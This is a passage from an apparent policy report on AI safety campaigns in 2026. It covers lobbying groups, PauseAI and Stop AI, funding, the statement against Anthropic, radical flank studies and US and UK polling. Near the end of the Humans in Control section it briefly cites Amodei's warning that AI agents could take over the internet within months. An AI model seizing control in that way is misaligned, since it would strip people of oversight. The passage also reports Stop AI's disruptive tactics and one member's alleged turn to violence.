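The treaty shows how hard it is to limit computing power without restricting useful tools. AlphaFold 2 needed far less than the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a similar model would be legal. But two other biology models exceeded the limit, though they have little in common with a general agent that acts by itself. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, and Evo 2, a 2025 model that reads and writes DNA, took about twice as much.

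The drafters would let the treaty's technical body exempt fields such as medical technology and self-driving cars. An exemption for biology would need its own safeguards, because a model that can design a useful protein or genome may also help someone design a harmful one. For that reason, Evo 2's developers did not train it on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants.

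## How do these campaigns differ from other AI safety campaigns?

People who want a treaty to stop frontier AI may fear the same catastrophe as people who want auditors inside AI companies. Their campaigns look very different because they disagree about which measures can pass, whom they have to persuade and whether an AI company can be an ally.

| Approach | On benefits | Main demand | Audience | Tactics | AI companies |
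|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional lobbying (Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI, Secure AI Project) | Large, and compatible with rules | Audits, incident reports, binding standards | Congress and state legislatures | Meetings, bill drafting, joint letters | Firms to regulate |
| Broad coalitions (Future of Life Institute, Pro-Human AI Coalition) | Large, if people keep control of the tools | Many protections; the institute also wants no superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Voters, unions, churches, governments | Declarations, advertising, public grades | Subjects of criticism, with no part in drafting |
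| Grassroots organising (Humans in Control) | Substantial | Safeguards, then a verifiable international agreement | Voters and presidential candidates | Volunteer training, local talks | Their promises are not enough |
| Direct approaches to legislators (ControlAI) | Endorses controllable tools | A ban on superintelligence | Individual lawmakers | Briefings, signed statements, advertising | Opponents |
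| Public protest (PauseAI) | Hopeful about useful AI | A pause on the most powerful general AI | Public and governments | Lawful demonstrations | Targets of protest |
| Civil disobedience (Stop AI) | Little emphasis | An end to attempts to build superintelligence | Companies, courts, the press | Blockades, a hunger strike | Wrongdoers to obstruct |
| Present harms (AI Now Institute) | Sceptical of many promises | Limits on corporate power and on harm now | Public and regulators | Research, public criticism | Concentrations of power |
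| Company-led advocacy (Anthropic, Build American AI) | Central to the message | Anything from federal testing to light national rules | Congress and voters | Donations, advertising, draft laws | Funders |

### Lobbyists and coalitions

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Encode AI and Secure AI Project do much of their work in legislators' offices. They need a majority to vote for a specific bill, so they ask for measures that resemble existing regulation, such as audits and incident reports, and argue that these leave room for innovation. Encode also has student members, who can tell legislators that they will live with the results longest. All three groups argue with companies over the wording of bills, but the two sides sometimes want similar measures. For example, Anthropic's proposals for outside evaluators overlap with ARI's.

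The Future of Life Institute spends more of its effort on changing what legislators think voters want. Its advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, and the institute said it could spend up to $8 million. The institute also helps steer the Pro-Human AI Coalition, alongside the Canadian research institute Mila and the philanthropic group Omidyar Network. The coalition's members come from four continents and include ARI. Besides coordinating policy, they want to work with countries other than the United States and China. They also want to design an alternative "stack", meaning the layers of technology from which developers build AI products, whereas few other campaigns propose to build anything.

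Such breadth has a cost. A legislator who meets a coalition behind 33 principles may not know which of them it would fight for.

The Future of Life Institute also grades AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, one company each from the United States, China and Europe. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models for anyone to adapt, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It said its customers can add the safety controls their work requires, and that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe is also a risk. The concern about concentrated power is fair, but a customer who wants to misuse an open model can also leave the controls out.

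### Lawmakers, streets and blockades

ControlAI tries to persuade lawmakers one at a time. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Its most notable early success was getting members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk. ARI's lobbyists ask legislators to support a clause, whereas ControlAI first asks them to agree that the danger exists. A lawmaker who agrees in public finds it harder to oppose a bill later, but has not promised to vote for one.

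PauseAI is a network of national and local groups that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. It organises lawful demonstrations, mostly small ones outside AI companies' offices. About 300 people attended its London protest in February 2026, its biggest until then, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The crowd that November was much larger, at about 1,000. When Transformer called such groups anti-AI, PauseAI replied that it opposes only artificial general intelligence. It said that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists, and that many had found it painful to conclude that a technology they loved might be an existential risk.

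Stop AI split from PauseAI over tactics. PauseAI says its leaders would not allow Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter to take illegal direct action, so the two founded Stop AI in 2024. Police arrested Reichstadter and two other Stop AI protesters after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in February 2025. That September, Reichstadter joined a hunger strike outside an AI company. Stop AI's members have also disrupted events held by people who share their fears about AI. One shouted abuse at a speaker and the audience at an effective altruism conference, and another interrupted an event with Yoshua Bengio.

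In November 2025 OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices after threats from someone linked to Stop AI. The group said a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It denounced him and warned the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI's American branch responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding, though PauseAI had helped to organise an earlier protest with the man.

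### Present harms and company money

Groups that focus on present harms often distrust the whole discussion of catastrophe. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic's safety policies have always focused too much on possible future disasters and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* also reports that criminals have already misused Claude for fraud. On this view, a company that talks about extinction can look responsible while its mistakes harm customers. The criticism applies most strongly to company policies, because a company chooses which dangers to test for, and less to campaigners who ask for protection from both present and future harms, as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* does.

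Companies campaign too, and they don't all want the same rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that campaigns for more AI regulation. Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that OpenAI told its staff it would not make similar donations because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has made large political donations of his own, and the company says that employees who do so speak only for themselves.

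A company-funded group can also support a bill while resisting the part that would bind companies most. In May 2026 Build American AI supported an Illinois bill on AI safeguards but criticised its requirement for third-party audits, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*. The group said it worried that badly run audits could become political. ARI shares some of that concern, but it would keep the audits and define the government's powers more carefully.

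### Humans in Control

Humans in Control wants safeguards now and eventually a prohibition, and it hopes to get both by organising volunteers. In August 2026 Jon Warnow succeeded Vael Gates as its executive director. Warnow had co-founded the climate group 350.org and helped organise the People's Climate March, and Gates thought the next few years would require that experience.

Humans in Control expects substantial benefits from AI but doubts voluntary safeguards, so it concludes that governments have to act. They will eventually have to act together, because any country or company left out could build a system nobody can control. The group thinks that governments lack political will more than anything else, and that an organised public can supply it. Someone could agree that governments must act together and still think that the main obstacle is technical, since inspectors cannot yet verify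 an agreement between rivals without exposing the rivals' secrets. The group accepts that its volunteers cannot solve that problem.

Humans in Control organises on a "snowflake" model, which Barack Obama's 2008 campaign made well known. Paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. If five organisers each train ten leaders, and each leader recruits ten people, the group has 550 volunteers and nobody looks after more than ten of them. If only three in ten leaders stay and build a team, the group has 165 volunteers. The model therefore depends more on how many leaders stay than on how many people sign up. Humans in Control says this too, and adds that it is too early to tell whether its volunteers will build teams that keep going without close supervision.

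Humans in Control's student programme shows how small the work still is. In a funding application, the group asked for between $25,000 and $75,000 to start campus chapters, beginning at the University of Virginia. Unpaid students would lead each chapter, which would get about $2,000 for events. The group planned to judge the programme by counting active volunteers, trained leaders, chapters, and the elected representatives whom students contacted and persuaded. Only the last measure would be evidence of political influence, and it is the hardest to establish.

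The group is focusing on states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where candidates are often still working out their positions and volunteers can go to events and ask what they would do about AI. In the near term, it wants whoever wins the presidency to take meaningful executive action in early 2029. A president has considerable authority over federal agencies and international negotiations, so this plan depends less on Congress than a lobbyist's does. In the longer term, the group wants a verifiable international agreement that bans developing superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. This is close to the ban in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, except that the group does not make public support a separate condition.

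Humans in Control has published its own list of ways it could fail:

- In-person organising may grow too slowly to matter in 2028.
- People may care about scams, jobs or children's safety without wanting to organise around a loss of control.
- The group may not earn trust across party lines, and it admits that its own team needs more political diversity.
- Volunteers may end up promoting policies that do nothing about the largest risks.
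- Technology or politics may change in ways it does not expect.
- Even successful grassroots pressure will not produce a treaty without diplomats, technical experts and political leaders.

The group has a response to most of these problems. For example, it runs remote programmes alongside local chapters, and its talks connect present harms to catastrophic ones. The timetable is harder to fix. If Amodei is even roughly right that AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, executive action in 2029 would come too late, and volunteers in early-voting states would have no special influence over decisions made in 2027. The group supports other organisations' efforts to influence the current administration and says its trained volunteers could switch to a new target, but it has designed its programme on the assumption that there is still time for an election.

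### Why opponents sign the same letters

These categories describe the campaigns' methods better than their aims. ARI and Encode signed the September 2026 letter asking the Senate for mandatory evaluations. So did the Future of Life Institute and Humans in Control, which both want to prohibit superintelligence under present conditions. Encode also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which includes such a prohibition.

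Someone who wants a halt has good reasons to support audits. A ban would need inspectors who know how to examine an AI company, and alarming audit results could build support for stricter laws. Similarly, a lobbyist working on a bill that could pass this year can also support a ban that is much further off. People who sign a joint letter therefore prefer its demands to the present situation, but they may disagree about what should come next.

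Individuals also cooperate across these divisions. Émile Torres, a philosopher who has called effective altruism "sort of a cult", appeared on Stop AI's podcast, even though many of the people who first warned that AI could cause human extinction came from that movement. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety hired the podcast host John Sherman as director of public engagement in 2025, then quickly parted with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk. In November 2026, Torres, Sherman and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, all signed the same statement against Anthropic.

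Cathy Rogers, a consultant to the research group Social Change Lab, thinks AI campaigners could learn from the climate movement's variety of tactics. Some climate groups try to change how everyone thinks, while others press for particular policies or buy shares in energy companies to influence them. She told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that this variety works because the groups agree on the overall goal. AI campaigners agree on less, since ARI wants frontier development to continue under supervision and PauseAI wants it to stop for now. A complete success for one would therefore be only a partial success for the other.

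### Who pays

Advocacy has received far less money than research. Michael Dickens, who surveyed the field for the think tank Rethink Priorities, reports rough estimates that work to get safety policies adopted receives less than a tenth as much as research. He also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that there are three AI governance researchers for every advocate. He thinks this imbalance is a mistake, since research reduces risk only if a government or company acts on it. Tax law is partly responsible, because many American foundations and donor funds cannot easily give to a 501(c)(4) such as ARI.

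The Center for AI Policy closed most of its operations in June 2025, citing a lack of funding, and said it had laid off most of its staff. It had promoted a licensing system for advanced AI and, unlike many lobbying groups, talked openly to congressional staff about catastrophe. It kept a small reserve to review important federal bills and support a network of volunteers. To reopen fully, it would have needed about $150,000 a month for at least six months. People close to the group disagreed about why donors had stayed away. Some blamed hasty hiring and internal disagreements, while others thought funders held advocacy to a higher standard than research because a clumsy campaign can do harm.

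PauseAI has also run short of money. A reader of its 2026 appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, asked how PauseAI would tell its volunteers that it had money only until October. PauseAI was still holding rallies in November.

The field depends on a few large donors. According to Transformer, its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's own main funder. The Future of Life Institute's money comes largely from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave it in 2021. The institute helps fund Encode, whose other donors include the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

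Several groups limit the donations they accept. Encode takes nothing from corporations, foreign governments or executives at frontier AI companies. Humans in Control refuses money from those companies' founders and most senior executives. Both accept donations from ordinary employees, and Encode says it has received some from staff at every frontier company who want their industry regulated. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an ordinary employee with shares in Anthropic may become very rich when the company goes public, and would still gain from its success.

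Indirect ties to AI companies are harder to exclude. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were both early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic's $20 million, enough to have kept the Center for AI Policy open for 11 years, went to Public First Action, a political group that ARI's president, Brad Carson, helped found. Such ties give opponents an easy line of attack, and groups that depend on the money have a reason to avoid offending the donors. They don't show that a donor has dictated anyone's position, and Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, now one of Anthropic's harshest critics.

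### The statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and a long list of prominent people declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement charges that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds its own successors) "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its safety image to win over investors, staff and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the center's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI three years earlier.

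Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) rightly calls the signatories a rare coalition. They include the leaders of Humans in Control, ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, the head of the Authors Guild and several prize-winning mathematicians. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, an accelerationist who writes as Beff Jezos, also signed. An accelerationist is unlikely to object to fast progress, so Verdon probably signed because of the passage about amassing power. Nobody from ARI, Encode or Secure AI Project is on the published list.

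The charge that Anthropic is racing has good support, much of it from the company itself. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes the share-sale filing in which Anthropic discloses that Claude writes over 90% of the company's code and that the company may "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. The institute also cites a report by the evaluators METR as evidence that AI has nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's development work.

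The claim about weakened pledges also has support, because in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unsafe development. The statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is a stretch, since news outlets covered the change at the time. The accusation of self-serving lobbying is more open to dispute. The institute says that Anthropic would not back SB 1047 until legislators had removed key provisions, and that experts criticised the company's leaked draft bill for weakening state laws. But the proposals Anthropic published in June would mainly burden Anthropic itself and a few rich competitors.

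The statement also does not establish that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. Max Tegmark calls it the "most guilty" company on self-improvement, but his own institute failed three companies in its index four months earlier, and Anthropic was not one of them. The signatories object mainly to the gap between what Anthropic says and what it does.

This reflects an old disagreement about whether a cautious company should build dangerous AI at all. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier, where they can study the most capable models and influence the rules. The signatories answer that Anthropic's success draws in money and talent and pushes competitors to go faster. If they are right, the company's warnings make the race more respectable without slowing it. Campaigners who attack Anthropic also risk convincing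 other companies that it is safer to say nothing about catastrophe, because nobody can then accuse them of hypocrisy.

### Do modest demands hide the danger?

Moderates argue that a bill needs votes from legislators who doubt that AI could cause extinction. Those legislators can support audits or incident reports for other reasons, such as concern about cyberattacks, and the resulting law creates inspectors and evidence that a later law can build on. A bill requiring a halt is likely to fail and so produce neither inspectors nor evidence.

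Advocates of a pause reply that legislators also judge how serious a problem is by what campaigners demand. If a group believes AI could kill everyone but asks for a yearly audit, a legislator may reasonably infer that an audit is roughly enough. Congress might then pass the audit bill and consider the matter closed. Dickens adds that dangerous systems may be only a few years away, so he wants campaigners to draft at least some laws that would be enough to prevent extinction on their own.

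The two sides partly disagree about whether weak rules lead to strong ones. Dickens looked briefly at historical cases and found that weak rules led to strong ones more often than not, as when early environmental protections gave way to tougher ones, though he also found examples of the opposite. He favours a moratorium, so this finding goes somewhat against his own side. But there was time to pass tougher environmental laws, and there might not be enough time to do the same for AI.

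Moderates also have evidence that talking frankly about existential risk may not move people, since that theme came last among those tested in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). That is a reason to open a speech with jobs or children, as Humans in Control often does, but it does not justify leaving out existential risk. A group can ask for an audit and say plainly that it does not think an audit will be enough. The signatories of the September letter came close to doing this when they called their demands a minimum.

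### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Some activists also claim that radicals help moderates by making them look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. Radicals might also discredit everyone on their side, which would be a negative radical flank effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities on 2,772 people in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants first read about a group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied separately. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels from cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year, and it either held peaceful marches or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same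 description of a second, moderate group.

Radical tactics increased support for the moderates. In the climate study, average support for the moderate group was 73.2 when the first group was destructive and 69.3 when it was peaceful. The effect was small, roughly a seventh of a standard deviation, and about the same size in the animal rights study. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison, identified with them more and so supported them more. The radicals lost support, but participants were no less willing to back wider animal or climate causes.

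Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either study. PauseAI has a radical aim and lawful tactics. If the same holds for AI, its demand for a pause would not make ARI's demand for audits more popular. Only groups like Stop AI would have that effect, and they would damage their own reputations in the process.

Later experiments give a less settled picture:

| Study | Participants and setting | Effect on moderates |
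|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | 2,772 people; animal rights and climate | Radical tactics raised support slightly |
| Dasch and colleagues | 485 on a British university's catering; 455 on American fracking | Support rose in the first study; in the second, the radicals lost support instead |
| *They’re going too far* | 1,407 Austrian adults; climate | Support rose only if the moderates distanced themselves |
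| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Climate protests of varying severity | No evidence of a benefit |

In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues used invented newspaper articles about peaceful, violent or mixed movements. In the fracking study, people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* has the most worrying result for campaigners. Extreme protests reduced support for both the protesters and climate policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme protests reduced it further. This contradicts the earlier finding that the wider cause came to no harm.

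Other studies find that an unpopular protest can still draw attention to a problem. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes research in which extreme actions turned people against the activists but may have increased concern about climate change. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* was more realistic than most studies because it showed people in Britain real news articles about disruptive protests. The 100 articles were chosen at random from two years of coverage, with widely read ones more likely to be picked. The preliminary results were mixed but mainly positive. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* summarises a 2025 review which concludes that radicals can either strengthen or weaken moderates.

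All these studies concern causes that most people had heard argued over for years. Many people have no settled view of AI safety. If they first hear of it through a blockade or a threat of violence, they could take the radicals as typical of everyone who worries about AI. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a contrast between the groups, because participants read about one straight after the other. They also warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents convinced the public that the two groups were the same.

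The Austrian experiment, *They're going too far*, offers moderates the most practical advice, which is to disown tactics they reject. PauseAI's American branch did so after the threats against OpenAI. It is harder for moderates to distance themselves from groups that differ only in demanding more, because they have signed many of the same texts as advocates of a halt. Opponents can quote the declaration that Encode, PauseAI and ControlAI all endorsed to portray a bill on audits as the first step towards a ban.

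## Does the public accept the case for safeguards?

Campaigners tell legislators that voters already want safeguards, and they commission polls to support this claim. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, shortly before it published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% wanted humans to stay in charge of AI, with strong oversight and accountable companies, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated development. The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points.

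### How a campaigner's question shapes the answer

Voters had to choose between two statements written by the institute. In Statement A, AI serves people instead of replacing them, humans stay in charge, and society prevents concentrated power, protects children, relationships and privacy, and holds companies accountable. In Statement B, AI progresses fast, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

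Someone who cares only about protecting children or only about privacy has to choose A. The 80% therefore doesn't show how many people want any particular one of A's goals, although the institute also asked about many of them separately. The institute also didn't mention the drawbacks A might have or the benefits B might bring, such as an earlier cure. Neither statement matched the view of voters who wanted fast development under a few strict rules.

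The institute asked voters whether they agreed with the single statement that superintelligence should be banned, as the declaration proposes, until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. In response, 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 22% took neither side. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, so this format usually overstates support.

In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters (margin of error 4.2 points), the AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation, measured how much the alternative affects support for a ban. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 57% wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was the data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. If Statement B had included some safeguards, Statement A's lead would probably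 have been smaller too.

The same survey suggests that voters prefer mandatory standards to either no regulation or an outright ban. They chose standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, and over a ban by 66% to 21%, the AI Policy Institute reports. But in a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress, more than two-thirds of over 1,300 likely voters backed the Sanders and Casar bill, Common Dreams reported. The bill would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Many people will support either standards or a pause if a pollster offers only one of them.

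Even when a poll question lists specific dangers, agreement may not be overwhelming. In September 2025, pollsters for the progressive group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" within a few years, giving weapons development and blackmail as examples. In the group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure, although those who said yes were agreeing only that such uses were possible.

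### Polls by bodies with no safety campaign

Universities, news organisations and polling companies have found large majorities too. Gallup ran its poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about the amount of regulation, and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covers particular rules. Two more polls began in the last week of September 2026. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran one, described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), and Quinnipiac University ran the other, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

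| Pollster | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2025 | US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, in Balara | December 2025 | Registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% to 20% |
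| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 1,320 people | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much |
| Verasight | July 2026 | 1,690 adults | Support independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment? Federal power to block a risky one? | 89%; 80% |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | How important is it for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems? | 91% very or somewhat important |
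| Quinnipiac University | Same poll | Same | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% to 9% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the United States developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

Gallup's result of 80% to 9% is close to the Future of Life Institute's 80% to 10%, even though Gallup mentioned a drawback on each side. The institute's wording therefore does not seem to have created the majority, though it does make those respondents look as if they had endorsed a whole programme.

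The 91% is one of the least informative figures, although Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites it as evidence that Americans want regulation. Quinnipiac didn't name a particular guardrail or any downside, and few people would call a guardrail unimportant. The 86% is better evidence of support for compulsory standards because those people accepted slower development.

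When pollsters offered several options for the pace of AI development, more people wanted to slow it than halt it. Quinnipiac found that 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, also describes a public that wants to slow AI without stopping it.

The answers on China are less consistent. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that 69% in Quinnipiac's poll thought it important to stay ahead of China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half in the AP-NORC poll called competing with China extremely or very important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. The gap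 between the two polls on China may come from the answer options, since "somewhat important" is easier to choose than "very". When Fox News asked voters to choose between caution and beating China, only two in ten chose beating China.

Most Republicans (58%) and Democrats (80%) in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey said the government had done too little. So did 63% of heavy AI users, which suggests that the demand for rules isn't just fear of something unfamiliar. In an earlier round, in February and March, respondents were asked who should lead on regulation, and 52% said the federal government, 15% said the states, and a third weren't sure. Supporters of preemption can cite that result, but people who want Washington to lead don't necessarily want it to cancel state laws.

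None of these questions asked people to give up anything themselves. "Slower development" is abstract, and people might answer differently if a pollster asked how many months of delay to a cancer treatment they would accept.

British results are similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that favours stronger regulation, surveyed 3,513 UK residents with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024. Of these, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. And 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. This gives some support to the argument that rules build trust, although people who say they would feel more comfortable with AI may not use it more.

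Americans may be unusually worried. When Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in early 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, among the highest shares in the survey. The median share was 34%, and South Korea's was 16%. Campaigners who want an international agreement cannot assume that people in other countries feel the same urgency.

### Do people believe in the benefits?

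Many Americans want the medical benefits that campaigners promise. Anthropic (2026) asked about hopes and fears for AI, and 48% put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes. YouGov ran the survey online in November and December 2025 with 51,993 people aged 16 and over, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. The most common fear was losing jobs to AI, which 64% shared.

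People can hope for a cure without expecting one. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and Anthropic's staff on when AI would be able to do various tasks as well as a skilled expert. Only 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff. Charles Jones, the economist who modelled how much extinction risk prosperity might justify, is a co-author.

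According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel between 11 and 23 August, asking half about 2027 and half about 2030. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% answered "don't know", and the researchers excluded them. Counting them as not expecting a discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the figure had risen to 44%.

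Even people who expect such a discovery may not expect to gain from it. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% thought it would do more good than harm. Gallup found that public attitudes toward AI became less favorable in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that Americans saw benefits for medical advances, but *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described them as divided about AI's effect on health care. The difference may partly reflect different questions.

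It is harder for campaigners to convince people that AI will make everybody richer than that it will bring new medical treatments, which many people already hope for. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 42% said AI hurt the national economy and 27% said it helped, while 56% said it hurt job creation and 21% said it helped (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

### How AI ranks among voters' concerns

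Voters can support AI safeguards in polls without considering them when they vote. In July 2026, Pew asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted to hear their district's congressional candidates discuss. Economic issues came first with 29%, including 15% who named the cost of living, followed by government ethics with 9%, immigration with 7% and health care with 5% (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). AI did not reach the 4% needed to appear in the published list.

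This is a hard test because each person could name only one issue. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI might have answered "the economy", and someone angry about a data centre might have said "electricity bills". Pew also asked before Amodei's September call for a slowdown. But the order had changed little by the election. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the war with Iran as voters' top priorities in late October. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey that also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

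*The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News' spring survey of senior congressional staffers, found that only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. A legislator advised by those staffers would see little electoral risk in voting against an audit bill, even one that most constituents supported.

Many voters side with neither party on AI, which gives campaigners an opening. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% agreed with neither party's policies on AI, the highest share for any of the 12 issues covered. The budget deficit was second, at 33%. A candidate from either party could therefore adopt safeguards without seeming to take up the other party's cause, and campaigners have reason to keep the issue nonpartisan. But many of the 51% may simply not know what the parties propose.

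### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Groups that campaign on AI's present harms often worry that warnings of extinction will distract the public from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then rated their concern about various harms.

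People who read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about them, and their concern about immediate harms did not fall significantly. With so many participants, a large drop would probably have shown up. All groups remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the claim that fear of extinction uses up people's capacity to worry. It does not show whether discussion of extinction crowds out other subjects in newspapers or legislatures, where space and time are limited. Participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, so the experiments are weak evidence about the effects of years of campaigning.

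Being concerned about AI is also different from being willing to act, and warnings of extinction do badly at motivating action. In March 2026 Social Change Lab reported a preregistered randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people willing to act. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

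The low score for extinction fits *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children did best. The paper suggests that extinction does badly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect the danger with their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but a ranking of messages cannot show which is right.

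Leading with whatever mobilises people most can build support for demands that don't limit catastrophic risk. Someone roused by a data centre's water use will naturally ask for limits on water, which a company can meet while training a dangerous model. Campaigners would still have to persuade these supporters to care about audits and release approval. The scores also come from the general public, and a small group deeply worried about extinction may do more for a campaign than a large one that is mildly annoyed. ControlAI has won over British lawmakers by talking about extinction directly, which suggests that the best message for legislators may differ from the best one for the public.

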